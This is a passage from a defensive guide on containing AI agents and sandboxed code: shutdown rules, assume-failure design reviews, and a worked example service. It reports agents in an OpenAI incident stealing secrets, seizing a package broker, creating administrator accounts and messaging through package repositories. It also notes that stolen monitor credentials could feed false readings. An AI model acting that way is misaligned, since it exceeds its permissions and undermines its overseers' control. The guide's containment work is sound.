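Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, because other runs could use the same broker. But agents had created the administrator account on 26 June, and a fuller investigation the next day could have found it eight days before the outage revealed it. OpenAI also says that its incident response leaders did not understand why the message board mattered in early July, although a team had seen an agent using it in May. A responder who has only some of the information needs an easy way to pause a run while others supply the rest.

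### The cost of five and a half hours

On 19 July, responders took the first steps to stop the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. The agents' most damaging actions inside OpenAI's own systems that day mostly happened during this delay. They read the stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, took over the broker's machine at 3 hours and 56 minutes, and created a new administrator account for the broker at 4 hours and 45 minutes.

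OpenAI has since given its safety, security and research teams 30 minutes from receiving a severe alert to establish conclusively that it is a false positive. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI announced the rule for alerts from systems that monitor models' reasoning, but it would suit infrastructure alerts equally well. The company separately aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor's finding. Even if both steps had taken the full 30 minutes on 19 July, a pause would have been due at 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets.

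The rule is a sensible change because uncertainty, which used to allow a run to continue, should now lead to a pause. But it might not have helped on 27 June, when responders thought they understood the alert. Activity can be unsafe even when responders can explain what the code is doing. The operator should therefore define a false positive as activity that stayed within the run's permitted boundaries, so that a real port sweep outside the sandbox could never qualify, whatever the purpose of the test.

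OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. It is working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert within a short time, for example because everyone is asleep.

### A stop that the code cannot block

An operator on the host can stop a container by freezing or killing its control group. Freezing pauses every process in the group, while killing ends them all, including any that a program starts while the kill is under way. Freezing preserves the contents of memory for investigators and is easy to undo after a false alarm, but it may take some time to complete, and the paused processes still occupy memory.

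Both commands depend on the host's kernel, so neither is reliable after a host failure. The operator then has to power off the virtual machine through the hypervisor or the cloud provider, or disconnect it at a firewall outside the host. Disconnecting it first is often best, because this stops data from leaving and preserves evidence. But it does not protect the other 19 customers' files from being changed or deleted, so the machine should not stay on for long.

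Operators have to keep the credentials for this outer control somewhere the code cannot reach. When responders began stopping the runs on 19 July, agents already had administrator rights over the surrounding cluster, so a stop command that relied on the cluster might have failed. The agents had also read credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them, but such credentials might let code send false readings. Alerts from the cloud provider's records or from a separate firewall are harder to tamper with.

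Stopping the running processes may not be enough, because cluster software often replaces a container that has died, and an orchestrator may still have jobs queued. The operator must also block new launches, as OpenAI had done for the evaluation by 20 July. The operator also needs a complete list of what is running. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything that used the family of models involved, but they found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

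### Rebuilding after the stop

If code has taken control of a host, the operator should replace the host with one started from a verified image. Searching the old host for damage is slower and less reliable, because the operator must find every change the code made. After 19 July, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts created by models and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages.

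Operators who replace a machine after a breach also need to replace its credentials. On 19 July, agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's broker with a signing key that earlier agents, running a different model, had left in a part of its storage that anyone could read. The key let them make new credentials at will, so they did not need to hide a program on the machine, and replacing the machine without changing the key would not have shut them out.

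If the operator issues new credentials while the old machines are still running, code on those machines may steal them. It is safer to disconnect the old machines, repair the flaw, revoke the old credentials and only then start the new hosts. Copied data also needs checking, since a saved script or settings file could bring the problem back.

Fast response cannot make up for slow detection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a 2026 case in which contractors at Anthropic's suppliers used a flaw to obtain an access key for models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the access had been open for several weeks. Halving the detection time would have shortened the exposure by a week or more, compared with 45 minutes for halving the response time.

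### When to shut down automatically

Every automatic shutdown will sometimes interrupt honest work. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the loss that an immediate stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping harmless work. Stopping at once, before anyone investigates, is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose that one of the 10,000 programs the example service runs each day is dangerous, and that an alarm catches it but also flags 1% of the harmless programs. The alarm sounds about 101 times a day, and about 1% of the alerts are real. If stopping a sandbox costs $1 in repeated work and prevents a $1,000 loss when the alert is real, each stop prevents about $10 of losses on average. That is more than it costs, so the operator should let the alarm stop the sandbox without waiting for human approval.

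If shutting down all 60 hosts costs $20,000 and prevents a loss of $1 million, an alert needs about a 2% chance of being real to justify it. The same alarm falls short of that, and using it to trigger a full shutdown would needlessly close the service a hundred times a day. These figures are invented, but in general small, reversible stops can rely on weak evidence, while large ones need either better evidence or a person's judgement.

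Some signals are reliable enough to trigger a large automatic shutdown because legitimate programs should almost never produce them. One is a connection from the sandbox runtime to an address it does not normally contact. Another is the use of a decoy credential, which grants no access and exists only to detect theft. OpenAI is adding tripwires like these to its research systems.

Attackers can also exploit automatic shutdown. If a forbidden system call in one sandbox shuts down the whole host, a malicious customer can deliberately interrupt the other 19 sandboxes. A signal that code can produce without escaping its sandbox should therefore stop only that sandbox. The operator can reserve automatic host shutdowns for signals that normally require an escape, such as the runtime starting a program it has never started before.

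Automatic action is most justified when harm grows faster than people can respond. A credential can be stolen in a fraction of a second, so even a 30-minute response deadline is too slow to prevent the theft, but an automatic rule may still revoke the credential before anyone uses it. Automatically stopping a long training run is harder to justify because an unnecessary stop can waste expensive work. If the run can save its progress regularly, a false alarm loses only the work since the last save and the time spent waiting. Operators who want to be able to shut down quickly should set up regular saving in advance, since responders will hesitate much less when a mistake loses little work.

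## How to review a design on the assumption that the sandbox fails

Two safeguards can each pass their own tests and still fail together if both depend on the same kernel or password. An operator can look for such weak points with an assume-failure review. The reviewers suppose that code has already escaped the sandbox, then work out what it can reach next and what still limits the harm.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* applies part of this idea to agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. It assumes that an attacker fully controls what the agent does, and it also covers harm from ordinary model errors without an attacker. But it treats the host's kernel and the container runtime as trusted, so it leaves out runtime and host failures. A full review should also cover those failures.

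### How it differs from other checks

In a penetration test, the operator asks skilled people to break in. They may find a flaw that nobody knew about, which a review on paper rarely does. But if they attack a sandbox for two weeks and never escape, the operator learns nothing about what lies behind it.

A compliance checklist compares a design with a list of recommended measures. NVIDIA's list for coding agents, for example, includes a separate kernel for the sandbox and a ban on reading files outside the project folder. The example service could adopt both measures and still give every sandbox the same password for the package broker. The lists are also unsettled. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026 and was still working on formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

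An incident review uses evidence from a real failure, which is better than a reviewer's guess but covers only the path that the failure took. For example, after an incident in its own tests of models' hacking ability, UK AISI published an account of what happened, why it mattered and what the institute was doing in response. The tests covered 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks.

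| Check | Where it starts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Assume-failure review | The code has already escaped | Routes that nobody knew about |
| Penetration test | The boundary is intact | Everything behind a boundary that held |
| Compliance checklist | A list of recommended measures | Measures that share a weak point |
| Incident review | Something went wrong | Paths that no incident has taken |

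The assume-failure review should usually come before a penetration test, because it needs only a few people and an accurate diagram. It can also make the test more useful, since the testers can start with root access to a host and see how far they get, instead of attacking the sandbox.

### Who takes part and who accepts the risk

The review needs people who between them have detailed knowledge of the sandbox, the hosts, the network and every service that the sandboxes use. It also needs an incident responder, who knows what the alerts look like to someone on call at night, and somebody who keeps up with what current models can do. An engineer from another team should lead it, since the designers will tend to defend their own choices. In a small company, four people might cover all of this.

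Suppliers that configure any part of the environment should attend the review. The open connection in Anthropic's cyber evaluations came from a misunderstanding between two companies, and a review attended by only one of them might have repeated that misunderstanding.

Some risk will remain after the repairs, and a named person has to accept or refuse it. At UK AISI, technical leads and senior responsible owners choose the safeguards for each evaluation. "Senior responsible owner" is the British government's term for the person who answers for a project's outcome. This is a good division of work because the technical lead explains what a failure would expose, and the owner decides whether the organisation can accept that risk.

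The person who accepts the risk must be able to pay for a repair or close the service, because otherwise the acceptance is a formality. That person should not be the sandbox's designer. Every acceptance should also have an end date, or a risk accepted for a two-week trial may still be there three years later.

### The UK AI Security Institute's protocol

UK AISI published a sandboxing protocol with its Inspect toolkit. The protocol helps a team decide how much isolation an evaluation needs, and it treats isolation as three separate matters:

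- **Tooling** covers which tools the model may use and whether it may run code.
- **Host** covers how well the sandbox prevents the model from escaping or compromising the machine.
- **Network** covers which outside systems the model can contact, including the internet.

The toolkit offers three ways to set up the result. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with, Kubernetes suits more complex environments, and Proxmox virtual machines are for high-risk evaluations.

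Andronchik and Lokhmakov use a short code from the institute to describe the single-operator situation they studied. The code includes H2 and N2, apparently the levels for host and network.

Separate ratings keep reviewers from overlooking an open network because the virtual machine is strong, which is a real danger when people describe a sandbox only by its technology. The host rating mainly covers runtime and host failures, and the other two mainly cover service failures. But a reviewer can't tell from the network rating whether a network rule would still work after the host failed, because that depends on where the operator enforces the rule.

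In June 2026, UK AISI also released its *Engineering Playbook*, a guide to building a platform for AI evaluations. One of its five parts, "Isolate", is about matching containment to the risk of the work, so that a simple question-and-answer test doesn't have to run in a virtual machine. Two other parts cover the system that passes requests to model providers and the platform that supplies researchers with data and computing power. Reviewers should look at these as well, because an escaped program may reach supporting services of this kind.

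### The steps of a review

1. List what could come to harm.
2. Map everything that the code can reach, including supporting services.
3. Assume each of the four failures in turn.
4. For each layer, record whether it still stands, what enforces it and which test shows this.
5. Mark anything that two or more layers depend on.
6. Rank the paths to harm that remain.
7. Give each repair an owner and a date.
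8. Run a drill.
9. Write down which events will trigger a new review.

The list of possible harms should include more than stolen data. If a program alters a library in the example service, other customers may get wrong forecasts and order the wrong amount of stock, even though no file has left the service. The list should also include harm to outsiders, since escaped code can attack other companies.

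### Mapping what the code can reach

A good map starts with a plain list of what is and isn't available inside the sandbox. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* gives staff who use coding agents a two-column table of this kind. It lists the project's files and a limited network connection as available, and the host's other files and running programs as unavailable.

Cloudflare, which sells sandboxes to developers, tells them to assume that sandboxed code uses every file, credential and network connection it can reach. It also warns that running a command as a separate user won't keep that command away from files in these sandboxes, because every process has the same capabilities as root. Reviewers should therefore draw the inside of such a sandbox as a single area.

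The reviewers then have to extend the map outwards. For each service the sandbox can contact, they ask what that service can contact and with whose credentials. They repeat this until they reach systems that accept nothing from the previous ones. In OpenAI's case, two steps would have been enough to get from a research sandbox to the package broker and then to the internet.

It is easy to overlook information that an agent can pick up inside the sandbox. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test in which researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Such details could help an attacker write a convincing email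 to the operator or guess the names of internal systems, even though learning them is not an escape.

Diagrams also tend to show the system as planned. Reviewers can compare their diagram with a month of recorded network connections, and any connection missing from the diagram needs an explanation. The records show only the routes that programs have used, so this comparison won't reveal an open route that nothing has used yet.

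### Asking for evidence

When someone answers "the firewall would stop that," the useful next questions are what enforces the firewall's rule and whether the code can reach that enforcement mechanism in the failure under discussion.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the example of a rule that forbids an agent to set a service's number of running copies to zero, which would shut the service down. If a gateway between the agent and the cluster enforces the rule, an agent with a stolen token can evade it by contacting the cluster's control interface directly. If the control interface itself enforces the rule, the stolen token doesn't let the agent evade it, provided the token still identifies its holder as an agent. Code that had gained administrator rights over the cluster could presumably change the rule in either place.

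Each claim about a sandbox has to be tested in a way that matches it, and AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and execution isolation* pairs each claim with the evidence for it. If no network traffic may leave the sandbox, somebody has to try to send some out. If memory has a limit, a test program has to use it up. If the operator destroys temporary files after each run, there should be evidence of the deletion.

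Tests of a rule should include a case the rule allows. The Kubernetes documentation for Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents' code, tells operators to try creating one sandbox that follows the security policy and one that breaks it. If the cluster rejected both, the second rejection would be weak evidence that the policy works. The policy also covers the short-lived setup containers that run before the main one, because an attacker could hide a dangerous setting in them.

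Software checks often cover less than people assume. Inspect checks that Docker has the features it needs, but UK AISI warns that it does not check for missing security updates. Inspect also truncates long command output, by default keeping only the last 10 megabytes of each stream, and may not report an error. A test whose only warning came at the start of a long log could therefore appear to pass.

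Reviewers can test what happens after an escape without knowing how to escape. They give a test program the control an escape would give it, for example by running it as root on a spare host, and see what it can reach. This is more informative than replaying an old attack. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left such replays out of their study because each one tests a single exploit and reveals little about other flaws of the same type.

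They also recorded "inconclusive" as a separate result, neither a pass nor a failure. This matters for products such as microsandbox, whose engine had no published flaws but also no public programme of automated flaw-hunting and no academic study. Its clean record may only mean that few people have looked for flaws. A review should record an untested layer as untested and rank the paths behind it as if the layer were missing.

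Exceptions need the same attention as rules. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, runs a platform on which a researcher can set a sandbox's isolation to "strict". According to METR's *Hardening high risk evals*, anyone who needs an exception has to name it in the configuration, such as access to a graphics processor or to a web search run by the model's provider. Reviewers need to read this list of exceptions, because one permitted exception gives a sandbox access to the whole internet while its setting is still "strict".

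### What older methods add

Engineers had ways of thinking about failure long before AI agents, and a reviewer can borrow from several of them.

An attack tree starts with a harm at the top and branches into the ways of causing it. Some branches need every step below them to succeed, while others need only one. Suppose the harm is that another customer's spreadsheet leaves the example service. In one branch, the code must take over the host's kernel and get past the egress filter. Because the filter runs on that same kernel, completing the first step also completes the second. Reviewers can see such dependencies more easily if they note beside each step the component meant to prevent it.

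Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction. Reviewers list the ways each component could fail and trace the effects. This brings up failures that involve no attacker, such as a host restarting without loading its firewall rules. Everything would appear to work, and customers might see the access to more websites as an improvement.

FMEA often scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies them. The product can mislead because a rare failure that exposes every customer might score 10 × 1 × 5 = 50, the same as a common nuisance that scores 5 × 5 × 2 = 50. For a sandbox, it is better to rank harms by how many separate things must fail before they occur, and then by how many people they would affect. Reviewers then don't have to invent probabilities, although they still have to judge whether two things are really separate.

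The *Application Container Security Guide*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2017, divides the risks among images, the registries that store them, the software that manages containers, the containers themselves and the host's operating system. Reviewers can check their map against these five categories for large gaps. The guide also advises operators to put containers on the same host only if they have a similar purpose and sensitivity, which limits what a host failure can expose.

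Kubernetes guidance adds rules that a cluster can enforce by rejecting any workload that breaks them. Its strictest standard for ordinary workloads, "restricted", bans privileged containers and direct access to the host's directories. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* also recommends resource limits on every sandboxed container and a network rule that blocks the metadata service. Neither the NIST nor the Kubernetes guidance covers what a particular package broker is connected to, so reviewers still need their own map of the system's connections.

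### The measures against the four failures

Most of the answers in a review follow a pattern, and reviewers can start from a general table and correct it for their own system:

| Measure | Inner failure | Runtime failure | Host failure | Service failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-call filter on the AI-written program | Holds in a container | Bypassed | Fails | Can only block all connections |
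| Filter and reduced privileges on the runtime | Nothing to limit yet | Hold | Fail | No effect |
| Read-only mounts | Hold if the code cannot change them | Hold where the host kernel enforces them | Fail | No effect |
| Immutable image | Next sandbox starts clean | Clean unless the runtime can write to the stored copy | Rebuilt host starts clean | Pinned digest defeats a swapped tag |
| Read-only package disk in place of a broker | Holds | Holds if the runtime cannot write to it | Code may alter that host's copy | No package service to misuse |
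| Egress filter on the host | Holds | Holds if it covers the runtime's traffic | Fails | Lets permitted traffic through |
| Firewall outside the host | Holds | Holds | Holds unless credentials on the host can change it | Lets permitted traffic through |
| Credentials in an outside proxy | Code can use but not read them | Code can use but not read them | Code can use those of every sandbox on the host | Code can misuse permitted requests |
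| Control groups | Hold | Hold if the runtime cannot change its own | Fail | Barely help |
| Shutdown from outside the host | Works | Works | Works unless credentials on the host can block it | Works once somebody notices |

The table is most useful when read down a column. An operator might have six of these ten measures, but a host failure could defeat five of them and leave only a clean image for the next start. The service-failure column shows the weakest protection. Apart from removing a service, the best protection against its failure is usually a limit in the service itself, such as letting a database account read only monthly totals.

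### Reviewing the example service

The example service runs 20 customers' containers on each host. Each host has an egress filter, and all the sandboxes can write to a package broker. Suppose the broker also fetches missing packages from the internet. The reviewers begin by listing the harms: customers' spreadsheets could leak, forecasts could be wrong, and escaped code could attack the operator or other companies.

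The reviewers then assume an inner failure. Root access in the container gives the code one customer's spreadsheet and the shared broker credential, but its program could already read the spreadsheet and use the credential. With that credential, the code can replace a forecasting library that customers on all 60 hosts may install. Any program can do this without an inner failure, so the reviewers move the library replacement to the service failures.

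The container runtime runs as root on the host, so a runtime failure would expose nearly as much as a host failure. The reviewers treat the two together.

If the code compromises the host's kernel, it can read the files of all 20 customers on the machine and send them to the internet. The container boundaries, system-call filters, read-only mounts and egress filter all depend on that kernel, so the reviewers mark it as a shared dependency.

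The orchestrator limits the damage better because it sends each host only the files for its current jobs and rejects requests for any others. The designers are sure that a compromised host therefore cannot get the rest of the customers' data, but nobody has tested this, so the reviewers record it as untested.

The designers had not considered that an attacker could steal data through the result file. The orchestrator returns this file to the customer and cannot check whose data it contains. An attacker who was a customer could take over the host, copy the other 19 spreadsheets into his own forecast and download it. Firewalls would not block the download, because the service has to let customers download their results.

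| Path to harm | What has to fail | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Program replaces a shared package | Nothing | Customers on all 60 hosts |
| Code uses the broker's internet connection | The broker's limits on fetching | The customer whose data the code holds, and outsiders |
| Code controls the host and switches off the egress filter | The host's kernel | 20 customers at once |
| Code controls the host and puts others' data in a result file | The host's kernel | 20 customers at once |

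The shared package comes first because nothing has to fail and the most customers are at risk. The host failure comes next, ahead of the broker's internet connection, because one flaw exposes 20 customers and leaves two ways out. Each repair gets an owner, a date and a test that has to pass before anyone can close it:

| Repair | Owner | Due | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the broker credential read-only | Package team | Today | A sandbox tries to upload a package and fails |
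| Put a firewall in a separate cloud account | Network team | 2 weeks | Root on a spare host cannot reach an outside address |
| Replace the broker with a read-only disk | Package team | 1 month | Root in a sandbox can neither change the disk nor contact a package server |
| Give each customer a virtual machine | Host team | 3 months | Root in one virtual machine cannot read a planted file in another |

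For up to three months, one kernel flaw will still expose 20 customers. The service owner can accept this, stop taking new customers, or immediately move the customers with the most sensitive data to their own hosts. The last option follows NIST's advice on grouping, and its only drawback is some unused capacity.

The drill takes place after the firewall is ready. An engineer gets root on a spare host with 20 invented customers, each with a fake spreadsheet, and tries to send one of the spreadsheets out. The responders know that a drill will happen that week but not when. The organisers record whether the firewall blocks the attempt, how long it takes for somebody to notice, and how long it takes to disconnect the host.

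Suppose the alert arrives in four minutes, but the responders need 50 more to find someone with permission to disconnect a host. In that case, the firewall passes the test but the shutdown plan fails. The organisers should also check whether the cluster starts a replacement with the same settings after the host is disconnected, and whether anyone can list the customers whose jobs ran on the host that day.

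### The repaired design and the risk that remains

In the repaired service, each customer's containers run in a virtual machine that the operator destroys at the end of the session. Packages are on a read-only disk. The sandboxes have no network route, and a firewall in a separate cloud account lets the virtual machines exchange data only with the orchestrator. No credential on a virtual machine can change that firewall or open another customer's files.

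Code that takes over the kernel beneath its container can now reach only one customer's data, unless it also breaks out of the virtual machine. Even then, the firewall would keep it off the internet, but it could still send data out in the result file. Limiting each result to 1 megabyte would slow the leak, though an ordinary spreadsheet would still fit in one result.

The owner needs some idea of how likely this is. Take the invented figures used earlier: one program in 10,000 is dangerous, a dangerous program has a 1% chance of taking over the kernel beneath its container, and it then has a 10% chance of breaking out of the virtual machine. At 10,000 programs a day, there is about one dangerous program daily. Over a year, the chance that at least one of them exposes all 20 customers on a machine is:

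- in the original design, 1 − 0.99^365, or about 97%;
- in the repaired design, 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%;
- in the repaired design with a virtual machine boundary ten times stronger, 1 − 0.9999^365, or about 3.6%.

The repairs help a great deal, but 31% might surprise an owner who had read only that the service now had "two independent boundaries". Nobody knows the true figures, and the last two results differ only in how strong the virtual machine is, which no drill can measure. The owner could reasonably accept the risk for sales forecasts and refuse it for medical records, which would then need their own physical machines.

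A malicious package could also get past the scanner and spoil forecasts without leaving its sandbox. The next review should start with the orchestrator, because all the hosts still depend on this one component, which handles result files from untrusted code and has access to every customer's data.

### When to review again

A more capable model should trigger a new review even if nobody has changed the sandbox. Anthropic describes the engineering problem as how to cap an agent's blast radius, and says that it judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too high for release in April 2026. The company expects broader release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defenders strengthen important systems and safeguards mature. The right decision therefore depends on both the model and its surroundings, and can change when either does.

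The design needs a review when the operator adds a service, because the service may add a route out, and when the runtime changes, because the new one may enforce different rules. The operator should also review the design after an incident at another company with a similar setup, after granting a lasting exception, and when the person who accepted the risk leaves.

People forget triggers that exist only in a document. A default-deny firewall can help enforce at least one of them. Because no sandbox can use a new service until the network team adds a route, the team can ask for the updated map before adding one. The same approach works for models if the orchestrator accepts only those on a list that the review's owner controls.

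### Testing between reviews

Operators can automate many of the tests from a review and run them every night. SandboxEval, a test suite that Rabin and colleagues published in 2025, checks 51 properties of an environment that runs model-written code. Its hand-written tests attempt what a harmful program might do, such as reading sensitive information, changing files and contacting outside systems. The researchers ran it on Dyff, an open-source platform for testing AI, and found that it described the platform's restrictions accurately and helped them see where to strengthen those restrictions.

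An operator can run such a suite after every change to the image or the host. But its tests run inside the sandbox, so they mostly show what a program can do before the outer boundary fails. For the example service, all 51 tests could pass even if the egress filter depended on the host's kernel. The operator also needs a second set of tests that starts with root access on a spare host, and a third set that misuses each permitted service.

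Fixed tests also cover only the cases someone thought of. In July 2026, UK AISI described how its engineers used frontier models to look for wrong settings in its own research platform. A model can try combinations that a fixed suite leaves out, and it can do so far more often than a hired tester. The model also needs its own containment, because it is capable and has been asked to find ways through the operator's defences.

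OpenAI announced plans in September 2026 for continuous automated testing and for safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough in particular conditions. For the example service, the main claim might be that one customer's program cannot expose another customer's data. A claim for each of the four failures would support the main claim, and test results would support each of those claims. A review that assumes the sandbox fails produces much of this material.

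The timing makes sense because the trouble with OpenAI's package broker began in a training run in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. A check made only before a model's release would have come too late. But these are plans, and their value will depend on whether a weak safety case can delay a training run that the company wants to start.

### Unknown flaws, old reviews and paperwork

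Reviewers can assume that the sandbox fails without knowing how. This partly answers critics of design reviews, who point out that the worst flaws are the ones nobody knows about. Reviewers can make the same assumption about the firewall, the orchestrator and every other layer. Combinations of failures are harder to review. Ten layers have 10 possible single failures, 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which is too many for any team to discuss properly. A team can discuss the single failures and the pairs of layers that share a kernel, a credential or an administrator.

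The criticism applies more strongly to routes that are missing from the map. Reviewers who don't know that the sandboxes can look up internet names won't ask what those lookups could carry. Traffic records and automated probing will find some of these routes. Penetration testers will find others, which is a good reason to keep paying for their work.

Reviews go out of date. If an engineer sets something incorrectly at a random moment, the mistake stays in place for an average of six months with a yearly review and 12 hours with a nightly test. A nightly test doesn't help when the change is a new service that has no test, so the operator still needs the triggers.

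Paperwork is probably the most serious of the three problems. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. It had a long safety case, which had given everyone confidence in the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was already safe, and that careful work would have revealed the danger.

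An operator can make this less likely by keeping the record short and rejecting any answer that lacks a recent test result. The findings and repairs for the example service fit in two small tables. The operator can also plant a mistake, such as a forgotten credential on a host, before a review and see whether the reviewers find it. If they miss it, the reviewers or the method need to change before anyone relies on their other answers.
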